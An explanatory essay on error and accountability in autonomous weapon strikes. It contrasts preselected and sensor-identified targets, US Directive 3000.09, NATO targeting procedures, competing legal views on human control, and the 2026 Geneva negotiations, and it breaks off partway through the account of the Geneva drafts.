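# Error and Accountability in Autonomous Strikes on Fixed and Moving Targets

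## Fixed, moving and sensor-identified targets

An autonomous weapon is one that, once a person has activated it, can select and engage targets without further human action. Such weapons predate the current dispute about them. The US Navy's Phalanx, which entered service in 1980, is a radar-guided gun that searches for incoming missiles, tracks them and fires with no operator input during the engagement. More than twenty other states have since adopted it. In *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems*, the international lawyer Sari (2026) notes that such systems have mostly faced enemy missiles and aircraft in places with few civilians. He expects better sensors and machine learning to spread autonomous targeting to more kinds of targets and places. A military lorry in a town is harder to identify than a missile over the open sea because many more of the objects around it look similar.

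People who debate autonomous strikes often begin by separating fixed targets from moving ones. A fixed target is a stationary object, such as a building, that a weapon strikes at known coordinates. A moving target is a person, vehicle or vessel whose position changes between detection and impact. The distinction matters a good deal for aiming. But people also tend to use "fixed" to mean "chosen by a person", even though a person can choose a moving target and not every fixed target is chosen by a person.

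### Whether the object moves, and who picks it

A preselected target is a specific object, fixed or moving, that a person chose before the weapon was activated. A sensor-identified target is an object that the weapon finds after activation and matches to a description, which engineers and lawyers call a target profile. The profile is the set of sensed features, such as a radar's emissions or the outline of a tank in an infrared image, that make the weapon treat an object as a target.

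Two hypothetical targets show the difference between whether a target moves and how it is selected. One is a radar station at surveyed coordinates. The other is a truck-mounted rocket launcher in a district where civilian lorries use the same roads. A commander who wants to destroy the radar station can point to it on a map and send a missile there. A commander who wants to destroy the launcher may know only roughly where it is. She can wait until a surveillance drone finds it and have an operator lock a missile onto it, or she can send a weapon to search for it. A target can be fixed or moving, and either a person or the weapon can select it, which gives four cases.

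| | A person picks the individual object | The weapon finds the individual object |
|---|---|---|
| The object stays still | A cruise missile flies to a building at known coordinates (Tomahawk) | A loitering munition searches for a stationary radar whose position nobody knows (Harpy) |
| The object moves | A missile follows the vehicle that its operator locked it onto (Javelin) | A drone searches an area for vehicles (V2U) |

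Tomahawk is a long-range cruise missile. Javelin is a shoulder-fired anti-tank missile. The soldier locks its seeker onto a vehicle before firing, and the missile then follows that vehicle by itself. Harpy is an Israeli loitering munition, a drone that circles over an area and dives onto its target. It has homed on radar emissions since the early 1990s. Russia deployed the V2U in February 2025. According to Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, the V2U can reportedly perceive, select and engage targets with no operator control, though the description of it as autonomous comes from Ukrainian intelligence.

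Aiming gets harder down each column of the table because the weapon has to follow a moving target. Across each row, the difference is whether a person or a sensor identified the target. Harpy looks for stationary radars, and no person need have examined the particular radar it finds before it dives. Javelin can chase a moving vehicle, but a person has looked at that vehicle.

Whether a target counts as fixed or moving depends partly on how long it stays in place compared with the weapon's flight time. A launcher that sits under trees for two days is effectively fixed for a missile with a ten-minute flight, although a planner can only guess that it will stay there.

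A weapon's hardware does not settle whether a person chooses its targets. Early versions of the Switchblade 600, an American loitering munition, flew largely under the control of an operator, who selected the target late in the flight. During the final dive, onboard guidance could pursue the selected vehicle even after the data link failed. Anduril, an American defence company, markets its Altius drones as able to carry out a whole mission with only human supervision, but its chief executive said in 2023 that an operator makes the final decision on each target. It can be hard for outsiders to tell whether a weapon acted autonomously, as with the Turkish Kargu-2. A 2021 United Nations report described its use against convoys and retreating forces in Libya without a data connection to an operator, and some analysts concluded that it had acted autonomously. The manufacturer disputes this. Just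 Security argues that autonomy depends on the choice to let a system act alone as well as on its ability to do so.

### Autonomous weapons, semi-autonomous weapons and decision-support systems

The American definitions that have shaped much of this debate appear in the US Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). Under the directive, a weapon system is autonomous if it can choose and attack targets on its own after someone has switched it on. The category also covers operator-supervised weapons, which can engage targets without an operator's approval but which an operator can override.

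A semi-autonomous weapon system is one whose users intend it to engage only individual targets, or specific target groups, that an operator has selected. It can still acquire and track potential targets, help to identify them, time its own fire and steer itself to impact, as long as the operator decides which target to engage. Tomahawk and Javelin are semi-autonomous in their ordinary use. Harpy is arguably autonomous, and so is the V2U if the accounts of it are right. Neither definition depends on whether the target moves.

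When a preselected target moves, it can become several sensor-identified targets during the strike. A "specific target group" means a discrete group, such as a particular formation of enemy tanks, and not a general class, such as every tank of a given model. Just Security describes a hypothetical brigade that launches a drone swarm at a formation that aerial reconnaissance spotted twenty minutes earlier. By the time the swarm arrives, the tanks have scattered to find cover. The 2023 wording doesn't make clear whether the drones may then search the area for single tanks that supposedly belonged to the formation. The commander selected a specific group, but the drones' sensors now have to determine which tanks belong to it, even though neither the weapon nor the order has changed.

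The directive's treatment of "fire and forget" munitions that lock on after launch raises a similar difficulty. The seeker switches on near the target and homes on what it finds within its field of search. The directive classes these weapons as semi-autonomous when crews rely on tactics and procedures to maximise the chance that only the selected target will be in that field. Crews can predict this with some confidence for a radar station on a bare hill, but for a launcher in traffic the classification depends on a forecast of where other lorries will be.

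The label affects how the Pentagon reviews a weapon. Most autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before formal development and three before fielding. Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt from this review, as are operator-supervised weapons that defend bases, crewed ships and certain other platforms against materiel targets such as incoming missiles. Designers of every autonomous or semi-autonomous weapon must allow commanders and operators "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Horowitz (2025), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems*, complains that officials and commentators keep citing a stricter rule that requires a human in the loop, meaning a person who must approve each engagement. US policy contains no such rule.

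The definitions given here follow the 2023 directive, which an unpublished version may already have replaced. On 5 June 2026 President Trump, in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), gave the Pentagon 90 days, until 3 September, to issue an updated directive and ordered annual reviews after that. In late September the South Korean newspaper Segye Ilbo reported in *미·러 주도로 빠진 ‘AI 무기 안전장치’…유엔 자율무기 규제 ‘후퇴’ 논란* that the new version was still not public.

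Much of the artificial intelligence now used in targeting is in decision-support systems, software that helps people find, rank or check targets but does not itself apply force. Project Maven, a US programme, runs computer vision over drone video and satellite images and marks objects for human analysts. Israel's Habsora reportedly cross-references telecommunications, imagery and location data before it generates an alert, for example to confirm that a flagged telephone is at a given address. Sari finds such tools at every stage of targeting but no existing system that automates the whole process.

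SIPRI (2025), a peace research institute in Stockholm, notes that a false identification by an autonomous weapon can lead immediately to lethal action, while one by a decision-support system causes harm only if people act on it. If software proposes a target and a person accepts it, the target still counts as preselected, however briefly the person looked at it.

The word "selection" is ambiguous when an operator tells a weapon to find rocket launchers and the weapon finds one. Sari observes that on a broad reading both selected the target, since the operator chose the category and the machine picked out a member of it. On a narrow reading only the machine did, but that reading leaves out the human contribution. Asking who picked the individual object avoids most of this ambiguity, while still recognizing that people have usually written the profile that the weapon matches against what it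 senses.

### The legal duties and four kinds of error

Three rules of the law of armed conflict apply to every strike, whatever the weapon. *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* (Wood, 2026) summarises distinction as a rule that forbids combatants to make civilians the object of attack or to attack indiscriminately. Precautions require those who plan or decide on an attack to take feasible steps to spare civilians. These include target verification, the duty to do everything feasible to confirm that the target is a military objective. Proportionality forbids attacks expected to cause civilian harm that is excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated. This rule comes last because attackers must establish that a target is military before they can weigh civilian harm against its value.

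A strike can go wrong in four ways, which the radar station and the launcher illustrate:

- Wrong place: a planner transposes two digits of the radar station's coordinates, and the missile hits a farmhouse.
- Wrong identity: an operator, or the weapon, takes a lorry loaded with steel pipes for the rocket launcher.
- Outdated function: the army moved its radar out last spring, and a school now uses the building.
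- Civilians present but undetected: the launcher really is the launcher, but a family is sheltering behind the wall beside it.

Better aim would not have prevented any of these errors. When the digits were transposed, the missile still went to the coordinates it was given. In the case of the outdated radar station, the planners hit the building they intended to hit but were wrong about what it had become. In the case of the family beside the launcher, the target was lawful, but the estimate of civilian harm used to decide on the strike left out the family.

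American policy does not cover the four errors equally well. Directive 3000.09 is meant to reduce "unintended engagements", defined as force against persons or objects that commanders or operators did not intend as targets, including unacceptable collateral damage. Mistaking the pipe lorry for the launcher easily fits that definition. The school in the old radar building fits less clearly, since a commander did intend to destroy that building. One could reply that he intended to destroy a radar, not a school, and the wording allows either view. It is easier to see how testing the missile would expose a faulty seeker than an old file.

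### Deliberate and dynamic targeting

Armed forces have two main procedures for deciding what to strike. In deliberate targeting, they research, review and approve known targets before a strike. Dynamic targeting is a compressed procedure for targets found or located too late for deliberate targeting. The following account relies mainly on Sari's reading of NATO's targeting doctrine.

Suppose planners put the radar station through the deliberate process. They begin with the commander's guidance, within limits that the alliance's political leadership has set on which sets of targets they may consider. During target development, analysts identify, locate and describe the station, work out what it does, and assess how much it matters to the enemy's operations. If the file is good enough, the station joins a list of candidates.

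The next step is quality control, in which reviewers check whether the intelligence is accurate and current and whether its sources are credible. Sari thinks this step will be harder to automate than most, because judging a source depends on qualitative assessments that are hard to reduce to formal rules. Validation follows. This is a formal review of whether the station is a lawful military objective and whether attacking it would comply with the rules of engagement, the orders that govern when the military may use force. The outcome determines whether the station goes on the joint target list, on a restricted list that attaches conditions to any attack, or on the no-strike list, a database of places such as hospitals and schools that forces must not attack.

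Staff then nominate validated targets, rank them against the commander's objectives, match each one to a suitable weapon and assess proportionality. Approved targets go on a prioritised list, which headquarters gives to the units that will carry out the strikes. Just before attacking, the operators must obtain positive identification, which means reasonable certainty that the object in view is the lawful target intended. They may use their eyes, electronic sensors or any other available means.

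The launcher will probably move before this process is complete. Planners may have known about it for months without knowing where it was, identified it but not selected it in time, or not expected it at all. In each case, forces use a shorter sequence: find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. A surveillance drone picks up a vehicle that might be the launcher. Analysts identify and locate it (the "fix") and keep a sensor on it as it drives. In the "target" step, staff choose a weapon, check restrictions, estimate the danger to civilians and obtain approval. The weapon engages, and someone assesses the result to see whether a second strike is necessary. NATO's version adds an "exploit" step between engagement and assessment.

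The criteria are meant to be the same as in the deliberate process, but people apply them less formally and much more quickly. According to US doctrine from 2018, which Sari quotes, targets in this procedure "might not be characterized to the same level of detail". The checks in the two processes compare roughly as follows.

| Check | Deliberate targeting | Dynamic targeting | Error it chiefly guards against |
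|---|---|---|---|
| Target development | Analysts build a file in successive stages | Shortened: staff gather what they can while tracking the object | Wrong place, outdated function |
| Quality control | Reviewers examine the intelligence and its sources | Shortened: staff judge reports as they arrive | Outdated function, wrong identity |
| Validation | A formal review covers legality and rules of engagement | Shortened: staff put the same questions under time pressure | Outdated function |
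| Civilian harm estimate and approval | Staff complete both before the target goes to a unit | Shortened: both happen in the "target" step | Civilians present but undetected |
| Positive identification | Operators confirm the object just before attack | Still required, with less background to compare against | Wrong identity |

The deliberate process gives more people more time to notice that something is wrong, but it is not safer in every respect, because their information may be older. The file on the radar station may be excellent but eight months old. In the compressed process, fewer people are involved and the file on the launcher may be only a few lines long, but the video is seconds old. If the vehicle pulls into a school playground, somebody may see it happen.

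Pressure on these checks seems likely to grow. The Pentagon revised its joint targeting doctrine in April 2026 without publishing it, so the 2018 edition is the latest the public can read. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, carrying a Bloomberg report by journalists who had seen the new text, describes a future in which AI initiates actions while people monitor, and the time from detection to strike shrinks further. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions and that the department's AI does not autonomously select or strike targets.

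Whether a target is deliberate or dynamic does not correspond to whether it is fixed or moving, and neither does whether a person chose it. A house that an enemy commander entered ten minutes ago is a fixed object but a dynamic target. A warship can stay on a deliberate target list for weeks while it moves from place to place.

Neither procedure, as described so far, quite fits a weapon that does its own searching. Sari expects that, for the foreseeable future, autonomous weapons will perform only tasks near the end of the process, above all matching a candidate object to a profile, because a weapon in the field carries far less computing power than a headquarters. If a commander sends a drone to hunt for the launcher, her staff can research rocket launchers as a class, confirm that they are military objectives, study the district and approve the mission. All of that work concerns a category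 and an area, but the drone then meets a particular lorry on a particular road. Unless a person is watching, the comparison between that lorry and the profile is the only check on the individual vehicle.

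## The case for letting weapons strike what people have chosen in advance

Some people who accept autonomous strikes hold the preselection view. They would let a weapon finish an attack by itself only if a person had already chosen the object, and they want a human to decide on anything a sensor finds after launch. Others hold the category-and-area view, which lets the weapon pick the object if people first set the category of target, the search area, the time limit and the confidence threshold. The threshold is how sure the software must be of a match before the weapon may attack.

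Both groups would let a cruise missile fly unwatched to a surveyed radar station, but they disagree about whether a weapon should also be allowed to strike a launcher moving through traffic unwatched.

### The preselection view

Supporters of preselection argue first that a staff can study a target it has chosen in advance. If the target is a radar station, analysts can count the houses nearby, learn when the road beside it is busy and compare the damage that different warheads would do. They can then estimate the civilian harm from striking that building at a particular hour, and the commander can weigh that estimate against the value of the radar. Preselection also leaves a record of who approved the strike. That person chose the building, and an investigator can ask them why.

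Daniele Amoroso, an international lawyer at the University of Cagliari, argues that attackers can settle proportionality beforehand only when the weapon does not loiter and the mission is deliberate. A harm estimate is a forecast for a particular place and time. If a missile launches at 04:00 and lands at 04:10, the planner has to forecast conditions around one building for ten minutes. The Harpy NG, a newer version of the radar-hunting drone, can search an area for up to nine hours and dives at any matching radar it detects. The planner would need an estimate for every spot where a radar might switch on, at every moment of those nine hours. Amoroso and Tamburrini, in *Toward a Normative Model of Meaningful Human Control over Weapons Systems*, single out this drone because it combines a long search with a limited ability to tell objects apart.

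The reasons for preselection rest on different facts. Staff can study the radar station's surroundings because it stays put, and an investigator can find a responsible person because somebody chose the target. A soldier who locks a Javelin onto the launcher has also chosen a target and can answer for that choice. But he has only glanced at the vehicle's surroundings, and it may be beside a bus by the time the missile arrives. Amoroso's limits therefore permit less than a rule requiring only preselection would.

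Amoroso and Tamburrini, a lawyer and a philosopher of science, assign the human three roles. As a "fail-safe actor", she stops mistakes that would lead to an unlawful attack. As an "accountability attractor", she is someone a court can hold responsible. Without her, commanders, programmers and manufacturers could each argue that they played only a small part in the decision and that the machine was unpredictable. As a "moral agency enactor", she ensures that a moral agent makes the decisions that affect people's lives, bodies and property. A person who chooses a target in advance clearly takes responsibility for it, but she can act as a fail-safe only if what she knew when she chose it is still true at impact.

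### Five levels of human control

In *What Makes Human Control over Weapon Systems “Meaningful”?*, a report for the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, Amoroso and Tamburrini argue that how much control is enough depends on the mission, the place and the way the weapon works. They adapt a five-level scale from the roboticist Noel Sharkey and attach conditions to each level.

| Level | Who does what | Where it would be acceptable |
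|---|---|---|
| L1 | A person selects the target and starts the attack | Anywhere, as part of the default |
| L2 | Software suggests targets and a person chooses among them | Anywhere, as part of the default |
| L3 | Software selects a target and a person must approve it before the attack | Deliberate missions against known, mapped objectives; dynamic missions in structured settings if a person confirms that no civilians are there |
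| L4 | Software selects and attacks, while a person supervises and can abort | Defence of sites and vehicles with people in them, as with Phalanx or the Israeli rocket interceptor Iron Dome |
| L5 | Software selects and attacks on the basis of goals that people set beforehand | Nowhere |

The cruise missile sent to the radar station belongs at L1, since a person selected the building and started the attack. L1 does not require anyone to watch the flight. Amoroso and Tamburrini relax the default to L3 for deliberate missions because people have already made the real targeting decisions during planning. The default still applies to a launcher in a town, so an operator has to choose the vehicle herself. Loitering, swarming and learned decision-making are all reasons for higher levels of human control, because each can make a weapon's behaviour harder to predict.

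States could lower the level for a given weapon only by international agreement. The two writers defend this caution by arguing that nobody can predict a weapon's behaviour from its programming alone, because its surroundings also shape what it does. Testers have repeatedly provoked image-recognition systems into absurd mistakes that a human operator would easily notice. The writers could accept Iron Dome with a supervisor because it shoots at rockets. They reject L5 for everything, though it is close to what supporters of the category-and-area view want to allow.

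### Sub-paragraph 1A and the text of September 2026

Diplomats in Geneva have made nearly the same distinction for a different purpose. The Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapons works under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts arms such as mines and incendiary weapons. From 2024 the group's chair kept a running draft of possible rules. The draft of June 2026, which Sari quotes, defined autonomous weapons much as the American directive does, but listed identifying a target as a separate function from selecting and engaging it. Sub-paragraph 1A excluded any system for which the people who plan, decide on or carry out the attack determine "the specific target or group of targets" that it will engage.

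Sari traces the first version of the sub-paragraph to December 2025, when the experts restored "identify" to the list of functions that make a weapon autonomous. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025) did not yet exclude weapons aimed at a specific target. By Sari's account, the experts added that exclusion on 5 March 2026, at first for cases where personnel choose "the specific target(s)", and later mentioned a group as well. Sari finds the reason straightforward. If people have already identified, validated and approved one object at a known location, the weapon has no alternatives to choose between, even if it uses a sensor to refine its aim.

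The anti-radar weapons HARM and Harpy illustrate the difference. An aircrew fires HARM, an American missile, at a radar the crew has already identified, and the missile homes on that radar's emissions. Harpy compares the emissions it detects with a library of hostile signatures and attacks any radar that matches. Both home on radio waves, but the definition covers Harpy and not HARM used in this way. Sari adds that a homing missile comes closer to meeting the definition if its crew widens the settings so that the seeker can select any target of a given class within a search area.

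Sub-paragraph 1A determines which weapons any special rules would cover, but does not itself permit or forbid anything. The ordinary law of armed conflict applies to all other weapons. The American category of semi-autonomous weapons makes a similar distinction for administrative reasons.

The line survived the final negotiations, and the definition became paragraph 25 of the experts' report. They adopted the report by consensus on 4 September 2026, their Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch, told a preparatory meeting for the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. Shortly before adoption, according to a United Nations transcript, he put on record that the experts understood a "specific group of targets" to mean a grouping determined by the personnel themselves, such as a particular formation they have identified. If people set only a category and the system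 chooses which objects within it to attack, the system still counts as autonomous. So a commander who sends a drone after "rocket launchers in the district" is using an autonomous weapon, while one whose operator locks a missile onto a particular truck is not.

The chair also said that the definition depends on what a system is capable of, regardless of what its designers intended. That is hard to reconcile with an exclusion that depends on what people did before a particular attack. Amoroso and Tamburrini mention the British missile Brimstone, which fits the usual definition of an autonomous weapon in only one of its operating modes. Judged by capability, Brimstone is always autonomous, but the exclusion seems to apply whenever the crew has chosen the target vehicle. The chair asked delegations to read the provisions together, which leaves some room for argument about weapons with two modes.

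Austria's delegate complained at the United Nations meeting that a few delegations had introduced fundamental changes at the last minute and that important paragraphs were gone. The International Committee of the Red Cross's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) had backed the draft paragraph 25 but asked for further limits on the types of target. None of this binds any state yet. In November the treaty's members agreed only to two more years of work on an instrument, with no mandate to negotiate a binding treaty, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026).

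### The category-and-area view

Suppose the commander wants to send a drone to hunt for the launcher. Her staff load a profile of that type of vehicle and limit the search to a six-by-four-kilometre rectangle between 02:00 and 03:00, when a curfew should keep most civilian lorries off the road. The drone scores each vehicle it sees against the profile and attacks one that scores above a confidence threshold set by the staff.

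The settings together affect how likely the software is to mistake a civilian lorry for a launcher. In an invented example, 40 civilian lorries cross the rectangle during the search, and at the chosen threshold the software mistakes one civilian lorry in 200 for a launcher. If the mistakes are independent, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.995⁴⁰, or about 18 per cent. With 20 lorries it is about 10 per cent. With 40 lorries and a stricter threshold that reduces the error rate to one in 1,000, it is about 4 per cent, but the drone would also be more likely to fly past the real launcher. The independence assumption is generous in one respect, because the software might mistake several lorries carrying the same load of steel pipes for launchers.

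Supporters take these limits seriously. Scharre (2023), an analyst at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, reads the US directive as ruling out autonomous weapons that have no limits on time and area. Under this view, people still make decisions, but about a group of possible targets.

Much of the legal argument comes from Wood, who points out that the principle of distinction governs how weapons are used and seldom makes a weapon unlawful in itself. He gives the example of an anti-tank weapon that cannot always distinguish tanks from heavy construction vehicles. Using it in a place full of diggers may be unlawful, but it may be lawful if destroying the tanks is critical, no more discriminating weapon is available, and the risk to civilians does not outweigh the military advantage. In wars between regular armed forces, he argues, distinguishing a tank or a bunker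 from a civilian object is mostly a matter of object recognition. He treats wars in which fighters blend in with civilians as a separate, harder case.

Jensen (2020), in *Autonomy and Precautions in the Law of Armed Conflict*, goes through the treaty article on precautions clause by clause and concludes that the law does not require a person to recognise the target. He reads the article as requiring an analysis that either a person or a machine can carry out, and future weapons may do this as well as people do, or better. He notes that the states in the Geneva talks have never agreed that the law requires human involvement in selecting targets. The Red Cross disagrees with him about who has to make these judgements, and lawyers also dispute whether verification can be complete before launch.

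Governments have generally made broader statements. The United States has long held that the law does not prohibit autonomous weapons as such, and that more autonomy could reduce misidentification and help forces notice civilians. In a 2019 statement that Jensen quotes, Britain argued that human control comes from the cumulative effect of many safeguards over a weapon's development and use. Türkiye came closest to the category-and-area view. In September 2026, just before the experts adopted their report, its delegate stated for the United Nations record that the text does not rule out autonomous functions within mission parameters that a human has authorised beforehand.

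Supporters also cite the record of existing weapons. Navies have used automatic guns against missiles for decades, and Wood adds the examples of missiles that lock onto radio signatures and anti-tank weapons that find armoured vehicles by radar. He considers all of them predictable, meaning that a commander can know what they will attack and foresee most of their mistakes. This record is most persuasive for similar targets, and forty years of shooting at missiles is weak evidence of how well a weapon would pick out a launcher among the lorries in a town.

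The practical argument for letting a drone choose targets within preset limits is that it could carry on when its radio link is jammed. If an operator must approve each object, an enemy can protect a launcher by jamming the link. The argument is sound, but it supports less than its users sometimes suggest. Preselection can still work if the operator sees the launcher for a few seconds before the link fails, because the operator can lock the weapon onto it and onboard guidance can finish the dive. Preselection fails when the operator never gets a picture, and in that case the category-and-area view has an advantage.

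Defenders of autonomous weapons often respond to stories of machine error by pointing to human error. The international lawyer Kevin Jon Heller makes the fullest version of this reply in *The Concept of "the Human" in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons* (2023). He argues that critics compare machines with a soldier who sees accurately, reasons calmly and does what he means to do. Decades of psychological research, he says, have found no one like this; real soldiers are tired, frightened and biased. Years earlier, the roboticist Ronald Arkin had suggested that machines might respect the laws of war better than people because they feel no fear or anger and can follow more cautious rules for opening fire. But Arkin also warned of "daunting problems", above all in perception, and Amoroso and Tamburrini take his assessment to imply that current weapons fall short of a well-trained, conscientious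 soldier in many situations.

Wood makes the comparison more exact, arguing that a machine that recognises uniforms need only do so about as well as a human combatant in a similar position. He draws on the Rendulic rule, from a trial of German generals after the Second World War, under which courts judge a commander on the information reasonably available at the time. A pilot does not have to notice what an infantryman in the trench would notice. By the same reasoning, a drone that sees the launcher through an infrared camera should be compared with an operator looking at the same infrared picture in the same few seconds. Whether the drone does better than that operator has to be tested, and Heller's psychological argument cannot settle it for a particular sensor in a particular town.

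### The radar station and the launcher again

Under the preselection view, the commander can have an operator lock a missile onto the launcher, or send one to its coordinates if it parks for long enough. If jamming prevents her from seeing the launcher, she holds her fire and the launcher may shoot. The category-and-area view also lets her use the hunting drone, though not everywhere. Wood's test would probably rule out the market district at noon, because commanders can foresee the lookalikes and the crowds, but it might allow the same road under curfew.

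If the enemy replaced the radar station with a mobile radar whose position nobody knew, the category-and-area view would be at its most plausible, because little civilian equipment emits like an air-defence radar. A commander who sent Harpy could be fairly confident about what it would hit, but much less confident about what would be next to it. Supporters of preselection would want somebody to look at the street first, because even a perfect match with a hostile signature doesn't show whether there are flats across from the radar.

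Critics of preselection can object that whether a person or the weapon picked the target is a poor guide to how dangerous the strike is. A person may have chosen an old radar building from an eight-month-old file, and the missile will go there even if a school has since moved in. Meanwhile, the rule would hold back a weapon that finds an enemy warship by itself on an empty sea, where there is hardly anyone else to hit. For the warship, Amoroso and Tamburrini would let states agree on exceptions, and they propose one for Phalanx. For the school, a supporter would say that the remedy is a more recent file, and that an investigator can at least ask the person who chose the building why she relied on the old one. If a drone selects and hits the wrong lorry by itself, nobody held a belief about that lorry for an investigator to examine. This is a good reply about responsibility, but it does less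 to protect the pupils, who are safe only if somebody checks the building again before launch.

The main objection to the category-and-area view is that people approve the search without knowing what it will find. Amoroso and Tamburrini raise it against a Dutch proposal that commanders could exercise meaningful control at the planning stage. They call this largely unhelpful for dynamic targeting and deeply problematic when civilians are present. The commander may know that launchers are lawful targets and that the road is usually quiet at 02:00, but not whether the vehicle the drone selects at 02:40 is a launcher or who is asleep in the house beside it.

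Wood's reasoning suggests the reply that such uncertainty is normal in war. Gunners fire at places they cannot see, and the law requires commanders to use good judgement about where and when to accept the risk. If the commander cannot predict with reasonable confidence what the drone will meet, she should shrink the rectangle, shorten the hour or keep the drone on the ground. This reply is convincing for a bare hillside or open sea. In a town, it depends on how well her staff can forecast the traffic and how often the software mistakes a lorry for a launcher, and she needs both figures before she can defend her settings. Even good figures would not account for the family in the house, because the profile describes a vehicle and the drone has no instruction to look for them.

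## The case for human judgment on each target and its intelligence

Some critics think that the preselection and category-and-area views focus too much on how an object is selected and too little on who judged that attacking it was lawful, and on what information. Supporters of the human-judgment view hold that a machine must not decide that a particular object or person may be attacked. Supporters of the upstream view hold that people make the decisive choices much earlier, while they research a target and analyse the intelligence about it, and that human control therefore belongs at that stage for both fixed and moving targets.

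The human-judgment view differs from preselection, though the two can sound alike. In the case of an enemy warship alone at sea, a person can judge beforehand that any ship matching the profile in that stretch of water would be a lawful target, without picking out that particular ship.

### The Red Cross position

*Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026), a position paper from the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), gives the most detailed version of the human-judgment view. It starts from the premise that the law of war binds people. Machines can carry out technical tasks, but commanders and combatants must determine whether an attack is lawful and remain answerable for the result.

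A commander who uses an ordinary weapon judges one target at one time. If she activates an autonomous weapon, she does not know which object will trigger a strike, or exactly when and where. The Red Cross concludes that she must judge every strike the weapon might carry out across the whole area and period, and allow for any change she can reasonably foresee. It counts each strike as a separate attack that begins at activation, because from then on the weapon can select and engage targets without her. After activation, she must, as far as feasible, keep gathering information and cancel or suspend an attack that turns out to be unlawful.

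Suppose the drone hunting the launcher could meet any of 40 lorries at any of a dozen places in the district. The commander then has to think about 480 combinations of vehicle and surroundings, and the streets might also change during the hour. Most of the Red Cross's proposals would make that number small enough for a person to manage.

The Red Cross would ban autonomous weapons whose behaviour and effects their users cannot adequately understand, predict and explain. It says these are likely to include certain swarms and weapons that use machine learning, especially if the software can change after activation. Read broadly, this ban could cover many drones that use trained software to recognise vehicles. The Red Cross would also ban autonomous weapons that target people directly. It wants a treaty to limit all other autonomous weapons, but gives no figures for how long they may operate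 or over how large an area.

| Proposed limit | Effect on the search for the launcher |
|---|---|
| Only targets that are military by nature | None, because a rocket launcher is a weapon |
| Limited duration and area | The search needs an end time and a boundary |
| Limited scale, including the number of strikes | The drone may not attack every match it finds |
| Only situations without civilians or civilian objects | No search in the district, even under curfew, because the houses are still there |
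| Supervision and a way to intervene, as far as feasible | Someone must be able to call the drone off; if that is not feasible, it must destroy or disable itself |

The first limit depends on the legal distinction between objects that are military objectives by nature, such as tanks, warships and military radars, and objects that become military objectives only through their location, purpose or use, such as a hotel while troops are sleeping in it. Objects of the second kind can lose that status between launch and impact. In its August 2026 working paper, the ICRC gives the example of a bus that carries soldiers and then returns to civilian service before the weapon strikes. The position paper adds that a weapon searching for utility trucks taken over by soldiers could easily hit similar trucks full of fleeing civilians.

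Limiting the weapon to purely military targets is not enough. The Red Cross considers an attack indiscriminate if a commander activates a weapon against a type of troop carrier where she should expect civilian vehicles to trigger it. Lawyers such as Jensen dispute how much of this follows from existing law, and the Red Cross cites states' disagreement on that point as one reason it wants a treaty.

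The position paper does not cover weapons that lock onto targets people have already defined, or decision-support systems. Its proposals therefore exclude the cruise missile aimed at the radar station and the Javelin that a soldier locks onto the launcher. Ordinary law still applies to both, but the new limits would not protect pupils in a school that has moved into the old radar building.

### People as sensor data

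The Red Cross's case for banning autonomous weapons that target people rests largely on how quickly a person's legal status can change. A soldier is a lawful target until he surrenders or a wound leaves him defenceless. Countries have not agreed on a single sign of surrender. France and Belgium treat a white flag as surrender, while the United States and Canada treat it as a request to talk. A sensor may also have difficulty distinguishing a soldier who is laying down his rifle from one who is about to raise it.

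Better software might learn to read more of these gestures, and human soldiers misread them too. Campaigners also make an argument that would apply even to a weapon that made no mistakes. Richard Moyes sets it out in a 2019 discussion paper on target profiles, written for Article 36, a British organisation that scrutinises new weapons.

Moyes separates weapons that apply force to a "where and when" from weapons that apply it to a "what". An artillery crew decides where and when a shell should land, while someone who lays a mine decides only what kind of thing should set it off. The mine therefore needs a profile, meaning the conditions that trigger it, and a profile never quite matches the targets its designer had in mind. An anti-personnel mine is meant for enemy soldiers, but a typical one reacts to anything that presses on it with more than about 10 kilograms, including a farmer or a goat.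 An anti-vehicle mine set at 150 kilograms reacts to fewer things, but both army and civilian lorries still set it off.

Moyes also considers a weapon that homes on the heat of vehicle engines. If one launcher and nine civilian lorries are each equally likely to pass it first, and it can strike only once, it has a nine in ten chance of hitting a civilian lorry. He argues that a commander must know everything likely to match the weapon's target profile, including things she doesn't want to hit. Testers would therefore have to try the weapon on ordinary lorries as well as on launchers. He would also consider banning profiles that change while the weapon is in use, because the commander would have based her judgement on a profile that no longer exists.

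Moyes is wary of trying to protect the family beside the launcher by adding an instruction not to attack if people are nearby. The law presumes that objects are civilian unless there is evidence otherwise, whereas the weapon would spare only what its sensors could recognise. Commanders might also feel free to attack in places they knew less about. He suggests that they should not count on such an instruction when they estimate civilian harm. That seems right for this family, since a camera that can spot people in the open may not detect them behind a wall.

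Moyes argues that when the profile describes people, the weapon kills them as sources of sensor data and not as people in any sense a human would recognise. He thinks allowing this would further dehumanise war, for soldiers as well as civilians. His distinction offers an answer to the objection that an artillery shell does not recognise anyone's humanity either. The artillery crew has at least judged that there is a target in that place at that time, while nobody has made any judgement about the individual who happens to match a profile.

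Moyes's proposed rule would forbid a drone that looks for a launcher's crew, but not one that looks for launchers and may kill the crew when it strikes. This distinction may matter little to the crew. His argument will mainly persuade people who already believe that the manner of a killing matters as well as its lawfulness. The argument about surrender requires less prior agreement.

News' *Why is the world struggling to regulate 'killer robots'?* (2026) describes a similar demand from Stop Killer Robots, an international coalition. The coalition wants states to ban autonomous weapons that target people or that people cannot meaningfully control, and to restrict the rest.

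### What states agreed in Geneva

The draft sent to the treaty's expert group in August 2026 did not ban targeting people, and it no longer limited targets to objects that are military by nature. The Red Cross proposed wording for both the ban and the limit. Its ban would have covered weapons "triggered by the presence, proximity or contact of one or more persons", as well as any whose target profile represents people.

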